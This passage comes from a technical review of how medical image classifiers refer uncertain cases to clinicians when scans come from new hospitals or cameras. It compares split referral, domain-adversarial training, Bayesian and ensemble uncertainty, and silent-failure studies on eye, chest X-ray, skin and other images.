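The tail also appeared in Bayesian networks. A ResNet-50 with Monte Carlo dropout had nearly the same distribution of scores, and its AUC on retained cases began to fall steeply once the referral rate passed 10%. Its AUC was 0.96 without referral but averaged only 0.86 over all referral rates. A clinic might refer more than 10% of its images, so the failure occurs at realistic referral rates.

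Pretraining on more varied images did not remove the tail either. REMEDIS, the training method proposed in *Robust and Efficient Medical Imaging with Self-Supervision*, starts with a network trained on ordinary photographs, trains it on unlabelled medical images to recognise two altered copies of the same image as a pair, and then trains it on labelled images from the home site. Srivastava and colleagues included unlabelled images of Indian eyes in the middle step. The model's AUC in India was 0.95 without referral, but its average AUC over all referral rates was 0.82, lower than for the ResNet-50 without this pretraining. Adding Monte Carlo dropout to REMEDIS did not prevent the failure.

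The middle step may even have done some harm. Using a two-number summary of the network's internal features, a simple classifier could tell American from Indian images with 63% accuracy before the step and 74% after it. Srivastava and colleagues suggest that the pairing task rewards any feature that distinguishes images, including contrast and resolution, which differ between cameras.

They also show with simulated data how a site effect can damage one class more than the other. Each simulated case has two features. The first averages 0 in class A and 5 in class B, so it is useful for diagnosis. The second averages 0 at the home site and 5 at the new one, in both classes. Within each class, the two features have a correlation of 0.4, so a good classifier at home uses the second feature to correct for some of the noise in the first. For these settings, the best linear score is

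f = 5.95 × (feature 1) − 2.38 × (feature 2) − 14.9

and it is wrong on only 0.3% of home cases. At the new site, the second feature is 5 higher and every score falls by 11.9. The average for class A moves from −14.9 to −26.8, which makes the model more certain than before. The average for class B moves from 14.9 to 3.0, and about 29% of class B ends up on the wrong side of the boundary. Typical members of class B now look doubtful, and the model refers them ahead of cases that are truly ambiguous. The classifier had learned a correction that was right at home and wrong elsewhere.

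The problem also occurs outside eye imaging. *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports that, on tissue slides from other hospitals and scanners, accuracy on the retained cases fell as the referral rate rose when one of the uncertainty scores was used to choose referrals.

### Chest X-rays from another source

Srivastava and colleagues repeated the experiment with chest X-rays. They trained on 191,027 images from CheXpert, a Stanford collection, and tested on 22,325 images from ChestX-ray14, a US National Institutes of Health collection. A model classified each of five conditions as present or absent: a partly collapsed lung (atelectasis), lung tissue filled with fluid or other material (consolidation), fluid in the lungs (edema), fluid around the lungs (effusion) and an enlarged heart (cardiomegaly).

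Different software extracted the training labels and the ChestX-ray14 labels from radiologists' written reports. The conditions were also more common in CheXpert, where each was present in 46% to 59% of images, compared with 2% to 12% in ChestX-ray14. Plain accuracy would be misleading with so few positive cases, so the researchers used balanced accuracy, which averages the model's accuracy on diseased images and its accuracy on healthy images.

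The difference in disease frequency can shift scores in the same way as the new camera. If a condition is present in half of the training images and 5% of the new ones, and images within each class look the same at both sites, every score is too high by log(0.95 / 0.05), or about 2.9. A score of +2 meant an 88% chance of disease at the training site but means a 28% chance at the new one. The model would retain such an image with a fairly confident prediction of disease, and that prediction would usually be wrong. A score of −1 now means a 2% chance of disease, but the model would still refer the image as uncertain.

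Subtracting 2.9 from every score would correct this case. Unlike temperature scaling, it would also change which images the model refers, because it moves the boundary. In this experiment, however, the images and labels had changed along with the disease rate.

The baseline, a vision transformer pretrained on ordinary photographs, had a balanced accuracy of 73.0% without referral and an average of 75.4% over all referral rates. Referral barely helped the model with Monte Carlo dropout, which had 73.1% without referral and averaged 73.5%. On X-rays from CheXpert, the same two models averaged about 96%. For three of the five conditions (consolidation, edema and effusion), performance fell at higher referral rates, starting at about 25% for consolidation.

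Some of this failure may come from errors in the labels. When the label-extraction software makes a mistake, a confident, correct prediction can be counted as a confident error. Srivastava and colleagues call the labels noisy, but their experiment doesn't show how many of the confident errors were labelling errors.

### Why AUC can collapse while accuracy barely moves

At 70% referral in India, the plain network that Band and colleagues tested had lost 37 points of AUC but less than one point of accuracy. The tail of false alarms can have this effect because AUC gives both classes equal weight, and healthy eyes can be the smaller class after heavy referral.

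Suppose a model retains 900 images after heavy referral: 760 diseased eyes with very high scores, 100 healthy eyes from the long tail with equally high scores, and 40 healthy eyes with very low scores. The new camera moved the scores of most other healthy eyes close to the boundary, so the model referred them. Accuracy is (760 + 40) / 900, or 89%. A diseased eye always scores higher than any of the 40 low-scoring healthy eyes, but it scores higher than one of the other 100 only about half the time. The AUC is therefore about (40 + 50) / 140, or 0.64. At referral rates above 95%, some of Srivastava and colleagues' methods retained images of only one class, which makes AUC impossible to calculate.

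AUC on retained cases can also fall without a change of site, as it did for the radial network on American images. Pugnana and Ruggieri (2022), in *AUC-based Selective Classification*, tested referral on financial data in which 6.7% of borrowers got into difficulty. They first referred the cases with the lowest probability for the predicted class, which gives the same order as entropy in a two-class problem. As coverage fell from 99% to 75%, accuracy rose from 94.2% to 98.0%, while AUC fell from 0.861 to 0.738. The model was rarely confident that a borrower would get into difficulty, so it referred most of the borrowers who did, and their share of the retained cases fell from 6.3% to 2.1%. Referral therefore removed errors efficiently even though AUC fell.

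Pugnana and Ruggieri also chose referral limits to maximise AUC. This raised AUC to 0.904 at 75% coverage, but accuracy stayed at about 94%. A falling AUC curve at a new hospital can therefore mean that the mix of retained cases has changed, that more errors made with high confidence are being retained, or both. Telling these apart requires the accuracy on retained cases and the share of errors referred.

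### Results of the attempted repairs

Srivastava and colleagues compared ten methods on both tasks, with six training runs for each. They summarised each referral curve by the area under it, the average performance on retained cases over referral rates from 0% to 95%. They chose all settings on home-site images. The table gives these averages, out of 100, and the calibration error (ECE) for some of the methods. The baseline is the vision transformer described above, and accuracy for chest X-rays is balanced accuracy.

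| Method | Eyes: accuracy | Eyes: AUC | Eyes: ECE | Chest: accuracy | Chest: AUC | Chest: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 91.7 | 86.8 | 0.104 | 75.4 | 83.6 | 0.205 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 93.0 | 87.0 | 0.103 | 73.5 | 82.7 | 0.209 |
| REMEDIS pretraining | 90.4 | 82.7 | 0.101 | 76.0 | 82.5 | 0.192 |
| Importance weighting | 91.5 | 85.1 | 0.089 | 76.1 | 82.2 | 0.201 |
| Split referral | 94.4 | 96.4 | 0.104 | 84.4 | 88.0 | 0.205 |
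| Domain-adversarial training | 96.0 | 97.9 | 0.039 | 84.6 | 88.2 | 0.152 |

Split referral and domain-adversarial training were the only methods whose referral curves kept rising on both tasks. The averages weight a 90% referral rate the same as a 10% rate, so they probably overstate what a clinic would gain at realistic rates.

The gains came almost entirely from better ranking of cases by uncertainty. Split referral doesn't change any diagnosis, and without referral, domain-adversarial training raised accuracy on Indian eyes only from 87.8% to 88.7% and slightly lowered AUC. The benefit varied by condition. For consolidation, average balanced accuracy rose from 66% to 83% with split referral and to 80% with domain-adversarial training. For atelectasis and cardiomegaly, where referral had not failed badly, no method was clearly best.

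### Split referral

Ordinary referral ranks all images in one list. *Avoiding Catastrophic Referral Failures In Medical Images Under Domain Shift* (Srivastava, Shenoy and Sridharan, 2023) introduced split referral, which ranks the images the model calls healthy and those it calls diseased in separate lists, then refers the most uncertain images in each, say 20%. In the camera example, a false alarm with a score of +3 looks certain among all images. But if most eyes the model calls diseased score above 5, the false alarm is one of the least certain in the diseased list and goes to a clinician.

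The method comes with a guarantee. Let K₀ and K₁ be the shares of images that the model calls healthy and diseased, and let P₀ and P₁ be the shares of those calls that are right among the retained images. Split referral removes the same fraction of each list, so K₀ and K₁ stay the same at every referral rate, and

retained accuracy = K₀P₀ + K₁P₁

The guarantee requires the observed rate of disease to rise with the predicted probability, but the probabilities themselves can be badly wrong. Under this condition, the least certain "healthy" calls are the most likely to be missed disease, so referring them raises P₀. The least certain "diseased" calls are the most likely to be false alarms, so referring them raises P₁. Retained accuracy must then rise with the referral rate, so referral by uncertainty always catches more errors than random referral.

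Ordinary referral has no such guarantee because it changes the mix of calls. If the scores on the diseased side extend further from zero, "diseased" calls make up a growing share of the retained images as more images are referred. If those calls are also wrong more often than the "healthy" ones, overall accuracy can fall even though P₀ and P₁ are both rising.

Srivastava and colleagues found that the condition held for all their models on Indian eyes. The condition could fail if a camera artefact pushed some healthy eyes to the highest scores, leaving fewer diseased eyes at the top of the list than in the middle. They leave such cases to future work.

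Split referral is the easiest of the tested repairs to adopt because it needs only the model's probabilities, with no retraining or diagnoses from the new site. A clinic would set two fixed thresholds instead of one, using scores from a batch of recent local images. Checking whether the guarantee applies is harder because it requires confirmed diagnoses for local images across the range of scores. On images of American eyes, the method lowered average retained accuracy only slightly, from 95.9% to 95.7%.

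Separate thresholds for each class can add to clinicians' workload in other designs. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (2026) examines systems that set their thresholds using labelled cases. Separate thresholds lowered the risk of releasing a patient who needed attention, but required clinicians to review many cases. A corrected common threshold reduced the number of reviews but released more patients who needed attention.

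Split referral also cannot help much when the scores contain little information. In Mardhani's transfer from APTOS to DDR, ordinary referral took 45% of the images the model called diseased and only 14% of those it called healthy, where all the misses were. Taking 20% from each list would have caught about 22% of the misses instead of 16%, barely better than the 20% expected by chance. The model barely separated diseased DDR eyes from healthy ones, so an eye it called healthy with high confidence was almost as likely to be diseased as one it called healthy with low confidence.

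### Domain-adversarial training

Domain-adversarial training changes the network so that its features no longer reveal which site an image came from. It uses labelled images from the home site and unlabelled images from the new one. The network has three parts: an encoder that turns an image into features, a classifier that diagnoses disease from them, and a site predictor that guesses the image's origin from the same features. Training adjusts the site predictor to guess as well as possible. At the same time, it adjusts the encoder and classifier to minimise

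(diagnosis error on home images) − λ × (site predictor's error)

where λ sets how strongly the encoder has to hide the site. In the simulated example, this training leads the classifier to rely on the first feature and ignore the second, so the scores no longer shift at the new site.

On the eye photographs, the method shortened the tail of confident false alarms but did not remove it. It also had the lowest expected calibration error (ECE) of any method compared. Lower ECE did not always come with better referral. For atelectasis, ECE fell from 0.21 to 0.15, but the referral curve improved only slightly. Split referral improved the ranking but left ECE unchanged.

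Other work suggests that the calibration gain may not be typical. *Transferable Calibration with Lower Bias and Variance in Domain Adaptation* (2020) found that methods for adapting a model to new data raised its accuracy but worsened its calibration. Those experiments used standard collections of everyday images, such as animals and office equipment, so the result may not hold for medical images.

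The method requires much more from a hospital than split referral does, because someone has to retrain the network on the original labelled images together with a set of local ones. These experiments had 733 unlabelled Indian photographs and 89,795 X-rays from ChestX-ray14 available for training. A hospital that has bought a finished product usually has neither the training data nor the right to change the network, so the manufacturer would have to retrain it for each site. Retraining can also make the model worse on the original population. On American eyes, its average AUC over all referral rates fell from 93.1 to 90.0.

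### Methods that did not help

*What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* lists domain-adversarial training and importance weighting as remedies for shift, but in these experiments, adding importance weighting to domain-adversarial training made the results worse on both tasks. Importance weighting makes home images count more in training if they resemble images from the new site. A site predictor estimates the probability g that an image comes from the new site, and the image's weight is g / (1 − g). An image with g = 0.99 has a weight of 99, and one with g = 0.01 has a weight of about 0.01. A single unusual image can therefore count as much as nearly 10,000 typical ones, and the network learns mostly from a few such images.

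However, when Srivastava and colleagues cut the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, to a tenth of its usual value, importance weighting worked much better on Indian eyes but much worse on American ones. A developer choosing settings on American images would therefore have rejected the version that worked better on Indian ones.

They also tried training a separate classifier for each answer (one-sided prediction) and two kinds of pretraining in which the network fills in hidden parts of an image. None of these prevented the failures. Training the network on the REMEDIS pairing task and the diagnoses at the same time still failed on eye images but largely corrected the problem on chest X-rays, though not as well as split referral or domain-adversarial training.

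## Why a Bayesian network may not register a new scanner or site

Predictive entropy misses errors on images that a new camera pushes far onto the wrong side of the decision boundary. Epistemic uncertainty has given mixed results in tests on real data, although it might be expected to do better because the sampled networks would disagree about images from an unfamiliar scanner.

*Uncertainty-Aware Longitudinal Forecasting of Alzheimer's Disease Progression Using Deep Learning* (2026) reports the expected rise in epistemic uncertainty on unfamiliar data. Its model was trained on one research cohort to forecast two clinical scores and the volume of the hippocampus, a brain region that shrinks in Alzheimer's disease. On 300 patients from another cohort, epistemic uncertainty was 1.21 to 1.47 times as high, while data uncertainty changed by less than 10%. In *Uncertainty-Aware Distribution-to-Distribution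 Flow Matching for Scientific Imaging* (2026), epistemic uncertainty instead fell on unfamiliar microscope images of cells, so the method treats an unusually low value as a warning sign.

### A pixel that never varied in training

Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues (2021), in *Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift*, explain what Bayes' rule does when the training data contain no information about part of a network. Suppose one pixel is 0 in every training image, perhaps because it lies in a black border. The network multiplies that pixel by a weight w, and the result is always 0, so every value of w fits the training data equally well. Bayes' rule gives

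p(w | data) ∝ p(data | w) × p(w)

The first factor is the same for every w, so the posterior equals the prior. The network has learned nothing about w, and each sampled network gets a random value of w from the prior.

Suppose the prior on w is normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and a new scanner sets the pixel to 3. If w connects the pixel directly to the disease score, each sampled score gains a random amount 3w, with variance 3² × 1 = 9. A single network trained with weight decay, a penalty on large weights, would instead ignore the pixel, because the training data give no reason for w to differ from 0 and the penalty sets it to 0.

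The table shows what this noise does to three images that the sampled networks agreed about on the old scanner.

| Score without the noise | Entropy, old scanner | Entropy, new scanner | Disagreement, new scanner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 0.09 | 0.38 | 0.18 |
| 6 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

With an entropy threshold of 0.15, the model would refer only the first image on the old scanner and all three on the new one. The Bayesian network has registered the change, but it still ranks the images in the same order. So at any referral rate, clinicians would see the same cases, and the share of errors caught would not improve.

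In a network with hidden layers, the noise also makes the diagnoses worse. Izmailov and colleagues prove, under some conditions on the weights, that if the pixel is bright enough, a sampled network gives every image the same class. The random weights determine that class, so the samples disagree about every image from the scanner, whether or not the original diagnosis was right.

The same argument applies to any weighted sum of inputs that was constant in training, not only to black pixels. For example, software often copies a greyscale scan into the red, green and blue channels of a network built for colour photographs, so red minus green is always 0. A coloured overlay at another hospital would break that pattern. A black corner alone does not make a convolutional network vulnerable, because the network slides the same small filters over the rest of the image. It is vulnerable if a pattern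 within small patches never varied in training. Pixel noise breaks such patterns, but shifting the image sideways does not.

Izmailov and colleagues tested this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a slow method that samples the posterior much more faithfully than dropout does. On small everyday photographs, a Bayesian network was more than 5 percentage points more accurate than a single network. When the researchers heavily pixelated the photographs, the Bayesian network was right on 44% of them, compared with 69% for the single network. The test used synthetic corruptions of small, non-medical images, and the method takes too much computation for the networks that hospitals would use. The mathematical argument doesn't depend on the size of the network, but the size of the effect on images from real scanners is unknown.

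One proposed prior gives a weight little freedom in directions where the training images did not vary. On handwritten digits with added noise, it raised a convolutional network's accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3%. The prior makes the sampled networks ignore unfamiliar directions, which protects the diagnosis but also removes a sign that the scanner has changed.

### Dropout, ensembles and variational inference

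Deep ensembles and Monte Carlo dropout avoid the noise because they use ordinarily trained networks. In an ensemble trained with weight decay, each member has w close to 0, so a pixel of 3 adds about 3 × 0 = 0 to its score. Monte Carlo dropout switches off units in one such network, which still ignores the pixel. In this example, both methods keep their diagnoses but do not register the new scanner.

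Without weight decay, training never changes w, so w keeps its random starting value. The members of an ensemble start from different values, so how much they disagree on the new scanner would depend only on how the programmer initialised them.

Mean-field variational inference falls in between. For a pixel that was always 0 in training, its distribution for w matches the prior, as in exact inference. For a constant combination such as red minus green, it cannot fully match the prior because it treats the weights as independent. On noisy handwritten digits, it classified 62.5% of images correctly, compared with 43.2% for Hamiltonian Monte Carlo and 70.6% for a single network. This may help explain why, in the RETINA benchmark, the dropout models were usually less uncertain about Indian images than American ones, while the mean-field ensemble was about equally uncertain about both. Differences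 between the images could also explain these results.

More exact inference would not necessarily solve the problem. D'Angelo and Henning (2021), in *On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks*, studied infinitely wide networks, which allow exact Bayesian inference. With common network designs, the uncertainty did not reflect where the training data lay. Henning, D'Angelo and Grewe (2021), in *Are Bayesian neural networks intrinsically good at out-of-distribution detection?*, found consistent results using Hamiltonian Monte Carlo on networks of finite width. Where the training data do not constrain the predictions, the prior and the network design determine the uncertainty, and the usual choices do not make it grow with distance from the training images.

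Disagreement can also shrink as networks grow. Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*, found that it collapsed in large Bayesian networks, and sometimes when there was little training data, although theory predicts more disagreement in that case. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) suggests that a wide network acts as an ensemble of smaller ones. In the earlier example, half the samples were 0.1 and half were 0.9, which gave a disagreement of 0.368. If those samples come from small networks and each large network averages 100 of them, the large networks all give about 0.5 and their disagreement is only about 0.003. Total entropy is the same either way, but the usual formula now attributes nearly all of it to uncertainty in the data, including the part that comes from the model's ignorance.

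### Feature collapse

In feature collapse, a network gives an unfamiliar image nearly the same features as a familiar one, and later layers cannot recover the difference. If the sampled networks differ only in their final layers, they will therefore agree on the unfamiliar image about as much as on the familiar one.

Ordinary training encourages feature collapse. Features that differ between two healthy eyes don't help the network recognise disease, so it can discard them. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) links feature collapse to a known tendency of classifiers to give all images of a class almost identical features. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) warns that feature collapse may leave a network unable to detect a change in the data.

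van Amersfoort, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *On Feature Collapse and Deep Kernel Learning for Single Forward Pass Uncertainty*, measured the damage. They trained models on everyday photographs and tested whether uncertainty could distinguish these from photographs of house numbers. One model classified 93.6% of the everyday photographs correctly, but its AUC for telling the two collections apart was 0.498, the same as guessing. A version with a constraint against collapse reached 0.959. The two versions also used different network designs, so the constraint may not account for the whole difference.

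Training several networks separately does not guarantee disagreement, since they may all learn to ignore the same things. Wimmer, Bischl and Bothmann (2025), in *Trust Me, I Know the Way*, trained ensembles of three networks on digits with a colour cue that gave away the class, then tested them on a digit they had never seen. With a strong cue, the networks disagreed almost completely and each was confident. With a single coloured pixel in every training image, they disagreed at first but began to agree again with further training. Without a colour cue, disagreement varied widely, although the test digit was just as unfamiliar. Disagreement therefore depended on the shortcuts in the training data as well as on how unfamiliar the image was.

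Collapse can be harmless in referral. Domain-adversarial training removes information about the site, and it improved referral. If an image of a healthy eye from a new camera gets the same features as one from the old camera, the diagnosis is right and the image doesn't need referral. Collapse is dangerous when an image of a diseased eye gets the features of a healthy one.

### Distance-aware output layers

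Mardhani's final layer was modelled on SNGP, the spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, build it by making two changes to an ordinary network. They replace the final layer with an approximate Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain as an input moves away from its training examples. They also limit the size of the weights in the hidden layers, which in networks with skip connections keeps distances between features roughly in line with distances between images:

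K_L × (distance between images) ≤ distance between features ≤ K_U × (distance between images)

The lower limit prevents collapse, and the upper limit stops a small change in the image from causing a large change in the features. *Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (2023) reports that this constraint reduces collapse, mostly because of the skip connections, and that training a network to reconstruct its input does not prevent collapse.

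Liu and colleagues justify the approach with a worst-case argument. Let π be the probability that an image comes from the familiar domain. The safest two-class prediction is

π × (model's prediction) + (1 − π) × 0.5

With π = 0.5, a predicted probability of 0.98 becomes 0.74 and one of 0.80 becomes 0.65. The argument assumes the worst case for the model outside the familiar domain, which is too pessimistic for most new hospitals, where a model still gets many images right. If π is about the same for every image from a new scanner, the formula also leaves the order of those images unchanged, as the random pixel weight did.

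The method depends on a meaningful measure of distance between images, but two scanners can produce very different pixels from the same healthy tissue, while a small lesion changes only a few pixels. Van Amersfoort and colleagues also showed that the uncertainty from SNGP's approximation shrinks as the training set grows, even in regions without data. In their example, uncertainty in those regions was high with 1,000 training points, but with 1 million it was as low as in regions with data. They propose a different approximation that avoids this problem.

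*Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) notes that SNGP needs only one network, so it also misses the uncertainty that comes from separately trained networks reaching different solutions. That review rates SNGP as equal to a deep ensemble at detecting unfamiliar data, but Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021) got a weaker result in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*. In their test of telling everyday photographs from house numbers, SNGP had an AUC of 94.0 out of 100, compared with 97.7 for an ensemble of five networks and 94.4 for a plain network.

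The constraint on the hidden layers is also a practical obstacle for a hospital, because the developer has to build it in during training. Mardhani froze RETFound's weights, so the constraint could not affect them. This may be one reason the uncertainty was such a poor guide on the DDR images.

### Priors placed on functions

A prior on weights gives a designer little control over what a network predicts for an unfamiliar image. Function-space variational inference puts the prior on the predictions instead, and the designer chooses one that is very uncertain. Rudner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Tractable Function-Space Variational Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, train a network with the ordinary variational objective, except that the penalty for differing from the prior compares distributions over functions instead of weights. Nobody can calculate this penalty over all possible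 images, so the method approximates it on a sample of "context" images. The network learns to fit the labels on its training images and stay uncertain on images like the context ones.

The result depends on the images used as context. Rudner and colleagues trained networks on everyday photographs and used uncertainty to distinguish such photographs from images of house numbers. With plain single-colour images as context, the AUC was 94.8, about the same as an ordinary network's 94.7. With a related collection of photographs as context, the AUC rose to 98.1, matching a deep ensemble, while accuracy barely changed.

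A developer therefore has to guess what unfamiliar images will look like. Using unlabelled images from the new hospital as the context would teach the network to be uncertain about all of that hospital's images, including the ones it diagnoses correctly. A better choice might be images with faults or diseases that the developer would want referred at any hospital.

### When disagreement can beat total entropy

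In theory, total uncertainty is a better score for referral than disagreement. If the averaged probabilities are right, the chance that a diagnosis is wrong is 1 minus the probability of the favoured class, which in a two-class problem ranks images in the same order as predictive entropy. *Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) proves more generally that the best score for selective prediction is the total uncertainty that matches how the task counts mistakes. Disagreement leaves out the uncertainty in the data, so a system that relied on it would fail to refer an image for which every sample gives a probability of 0.5, even though the diagnosis is no better than chance.

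Disagreement also did worse than the probability of the favoured class in tests on familiar data, as measured by the retained error averaged over all coverage levels. *Quantifying the Uncertainty of Foundation Models with Singular Value Ensembles* (2026) reports 2.8% for the probability and about 3.5% for disagreement on everyday photographs. Sadib and colleagues got 3.1% and 4.5% on thyroid ultrasound. However, in both the 2025 and the 2026 work on everyday photographs, disagreement did well at detecting that an image came from a different collection.

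At a new hospital the averaged probabilities may be wrong, so the theory no longer guarantees that total entropy is the best way to choose which images to refer. Suppose two images have the same average probability, 0.9, and therefore the same total entropy. For the first image every sample gives 0.9, while for the second the samples range from 0.6 to 1.0. If the model makes more mistakes on images of the second kind, disagreement between samples can separate the two kinds but total entropy cannot. Disagreement helps only if it varies between images at the new site and is highest where the model makes mistakes. It doesn't help when a change affects every image equally or when the networks ignore the change.

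The thyroid networks show that a system can detect a new site yet find errors only slightly better than random referral would. Sadib and colleagues set a limit on disagreement that half of the home images would pass. Only 126 of the 614 outside images (20.5%) passed it, so disagreement was clearly higher on the outside images. Together with a rule for intermediate probabilities, this limit led the system to refer 84% of them. The published counts imply that the referred images contained about 182 of the model's 204 mistakes, or 89%, compared with the 84% that random referral would have caught.

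With the looser limit, which was the main setting on the home data, the system referred 63% of the outside images and caught about 59% of the mistakes, slightly fewer than random referral would have. It referred all 42 cancers that the model had classified as benign, but only about half of the model's 162 false alarms. The system combines disagreement with strict probability limits, so these figures do not measure disagreement alone.

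A hospital could still use the average disagreement over a batch of images to detect that something has changed, if it treats an unusual fall as a warning too. Total entropy is the better default for choosing which patients' images a clinician should read, and disagreement should replace it only after a check against confirmed local diagnoses.

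## Confident errors that none of the tested scores catches

Referring images by entropy, disagreement or the probability of the favoured class can select different patients for a clinician to review, but some errors are missed by all three scores. Researchers have compared these scores and several more elaborate ones on many kinds of medical image, and none was consistently best, even when the hospital stayed the same.

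### Nine scores without a deliberate shift

*Failure Detection in Medical Image Classification* (Bernhardt, De Sousa Ribeiro and Glocker, 2022) compared nine ways of scoring confidence. The simplest was the softmax score, the probability that an ordinary network assigns to its predicted class. The others included Monte Carlo dropout, an ensemble of three networks and two further approximations to Bayesian inference. The paper also tested TrustScore, which compares an image's features with those of the training images, and ConfidNet, a small extra network that learns to predict when the main one is wrong.

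The six collections covered bowel tissue slides, kidney cells, abdominal CT, breast ultrasound, chest X-rays and the American retinal photographs from EyePACS. Only the tissue slides came from different clinical centres for training and testing.

On every collection, the scores gave a correct diagnosis higher confidence than a wrong one more than 75% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. But when Bernhardt and colleagues set the threshold so that clinicians would receive 20% of the correct diagnoses, the model retained a high share of its mistakes on most collections. None of the advanced methods consistently beat the softmax score. The researchers repeated the test with two other network designs, using only the methods that took little enough computation to rerun, and got the same result.

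Every network in the study was trained with dropout, so the methods differed only in how they scored confidence. In the RETINA benchmark, the plain network was trained without dropout, so part of the gap there between Monte Carlo dropout and the plain network may come from the training rather than the Bayesian averaging. Ensembles improved the diagnoses, with AUC on EyePACS rising from 0.899 for one network to 0.918 for three, but they were not consistently better at ranking their own mistakes.

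### Four tasks with three kinds of shift

Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger (2023), in *Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification*, ran a similar comparison with shifts added, using the evaluation method of the earlier FD-Shifts benchmark. They used four tasks:

- For skin photographs, the model classified lesions as benign or malignant. The researchers held out all images from one clinic, either Memorial Sloan Kettering in New York or Hospital Clínic in Barcelona. In a separate test they held out two types of lesion, one benign (keratosis-like) and one that they counted as malignant (actinic keratosis).
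- For chest X-rays, they pooled CheXpert, ChestX-ray14 and MIMIC-CXR, a collection from a Boston hospital, and held out either CheXpert or ChestX-ray14.
- For fluorescence microscopy of cells, they held out 10 of the 51 batches in which the laboratory had taken the images.
- For lung nodules on CT, they held out nodules with spiky edges or nodules with low texture ratings.

They also made corrupted copies of the test images in all four tasks, changing the brightness or adding blur, distortion or noise.

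The scores included softmax, predictive entropy, three versions of Monte Carlo dropout and ConfidNet. Two other methods, Deep Gamblers and one by DeVries and Taylor, train the network itself to produce a confidence score. The table gives the retained error (in percent, where lower is better) for four of the scores, averaged over all referral rates and three training runs.

| Task and test images | Softmax | Monte Carlo dropout | Deep Gamblers with dropout | DeVries and Taylor |
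|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-ray, no shift | 15.3 | 14.9 | 14.4 | 14.7 |
| Chest X-ray, corrupted | 18.6 | 17.9 | 19.0 | 18.4 |
| Chest X-ray, new source | 23.1 | 22.1 | 24.4 | 23.5 |
| Skin, no shift | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| Skin, corrupted | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| Skin, new clinic | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Skin, new lesion types | 49.3 | 49.3 | 50.1 | 45.5 |
| Cells, no shift | 13.3 | 12.6 | 7.5 | 12.9 |
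| Cells, corrupted | 55.6 | 56.5 | 54.3 | 62.3 |
| Cells, new batches | 32.4 | 31.8 | 33.2 | 51.4 |
| Lung nodules, no shift | 6.7 | 5.8 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Lung nodules, corrupted | 8.2 | 7.1 | 9.0 | 9.4 |
| Lung nodules, new types | 12.1 | 11.5 | 12.9 | 20.2 |

Monte Carlo dropout was the best score overall. It beat softmax in eight rows, tied in the four skin rows and lost in one. But the gain was small compared with the increase in error caused by the shift. On chest X-rays from a new source, its average error was 22.1%, against 23.1% for softmax, while the new source had raised the error of both methods by more than seven points. Deep Gamblers with dropout did best on three of the four tasks without shift but lost most of that advantage once the images changed. DeVries and Taylor's method, though designed for unfamiliar images, was worse than softmax in seven of the nine rows with a shift.

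Softmax's worst result on a real shift was on the new lesion types. Random referral leaves the error rate unchanged, so an average error rate of 49% means that the model misclassified about half or more of these lesions, or that its confidence ranked them worse than chance. The same problem occurs in pathology models with cancer types absent from training.

Most lesions in these collections are probably benign, so the other skin figures are less reassuring than they look. If 2% of lesions were malignant, a model that called every lesion benign would be wrong only 2% of the time.

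The averages also combine opposite results from different hospitals. DeVries and Taylor's method was the best when New York was the new clinic but fell behind when Barcelona was. On chest X-rays, Monte Carlo dropout made results worse on darkened images and better on brightened ones. A hospital group that tested the scores at one outside site could therefore pick the wrong one for the next.

Bungert and colleagues concluded that none of the scores could reliably prevent silent errors, and that the systems were not dependable enough for high-stakes clinical use. They then examined the images to find out where the silent errors came from.

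### Where silent errors sit among the images

Their tool, SF-Visuals, maps a test collection by compressing the features that the classifier computes for each image into three dimensions, so that images the classifier treats as similar appear close together. A user can colour the points by class, by hospital or by whether the confidence score caught the error, and click on a point to see the image. For each group, such as malignant lesions from the new clinic, the tool finds nine clusters and displays the image nearest the centre of each. It also lists the model's most confident errors.

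On the skin photographs from New York, most silent errors were at the border between the benign and malignant clusters, where confidence should have been low. Others were outliers far from both clusters, and the rest were deep inside the wrong cluster. Some malignant lesions from the new clinic were smaller, brighter and rounder than those in the training data, so the classifier placed them among the benign ones. Scores based on the classifier's output are unlikely to catch such lesions, because the output is almost the same as for benign ones.

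Models mistook benign lesions of the new types for malignant ones because they had rough skin and irregular outlines, like the malignant lesions from training. The two confident errors that Bungert and colleagues show fit this pattern. Brightening a skin photograph or CT image could also make a malignant lesion look benign.

One score can catch an error that another misses. For one image from a new clinic, softmax gave the wrong diagnosis low confidence and would have referred the image, while Deep Gamblers gave the same diagnosis high confidence. In another severe error, a skin lesion deep inside the benign cluster may have been mislabeled. The maps suggest causes but don't measure how common each one is, because the examples were hand-picked and compressing features into three dimensions can distort distances. On the chest X-rays, the tool showed that images from the new source were blurrier,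 but Bungert and colleagues could not say more without a clinical expert.

### Shortcuts tied to the source hospital

A network can also be confident for reasons unrelated to disease. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) and from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York. Pneumonia was present in 1.2% of the NIH images and 34.2% of the Mount Sinai images. A separate network correctly identified the source hospital for more than 99.9% of the images from each source.

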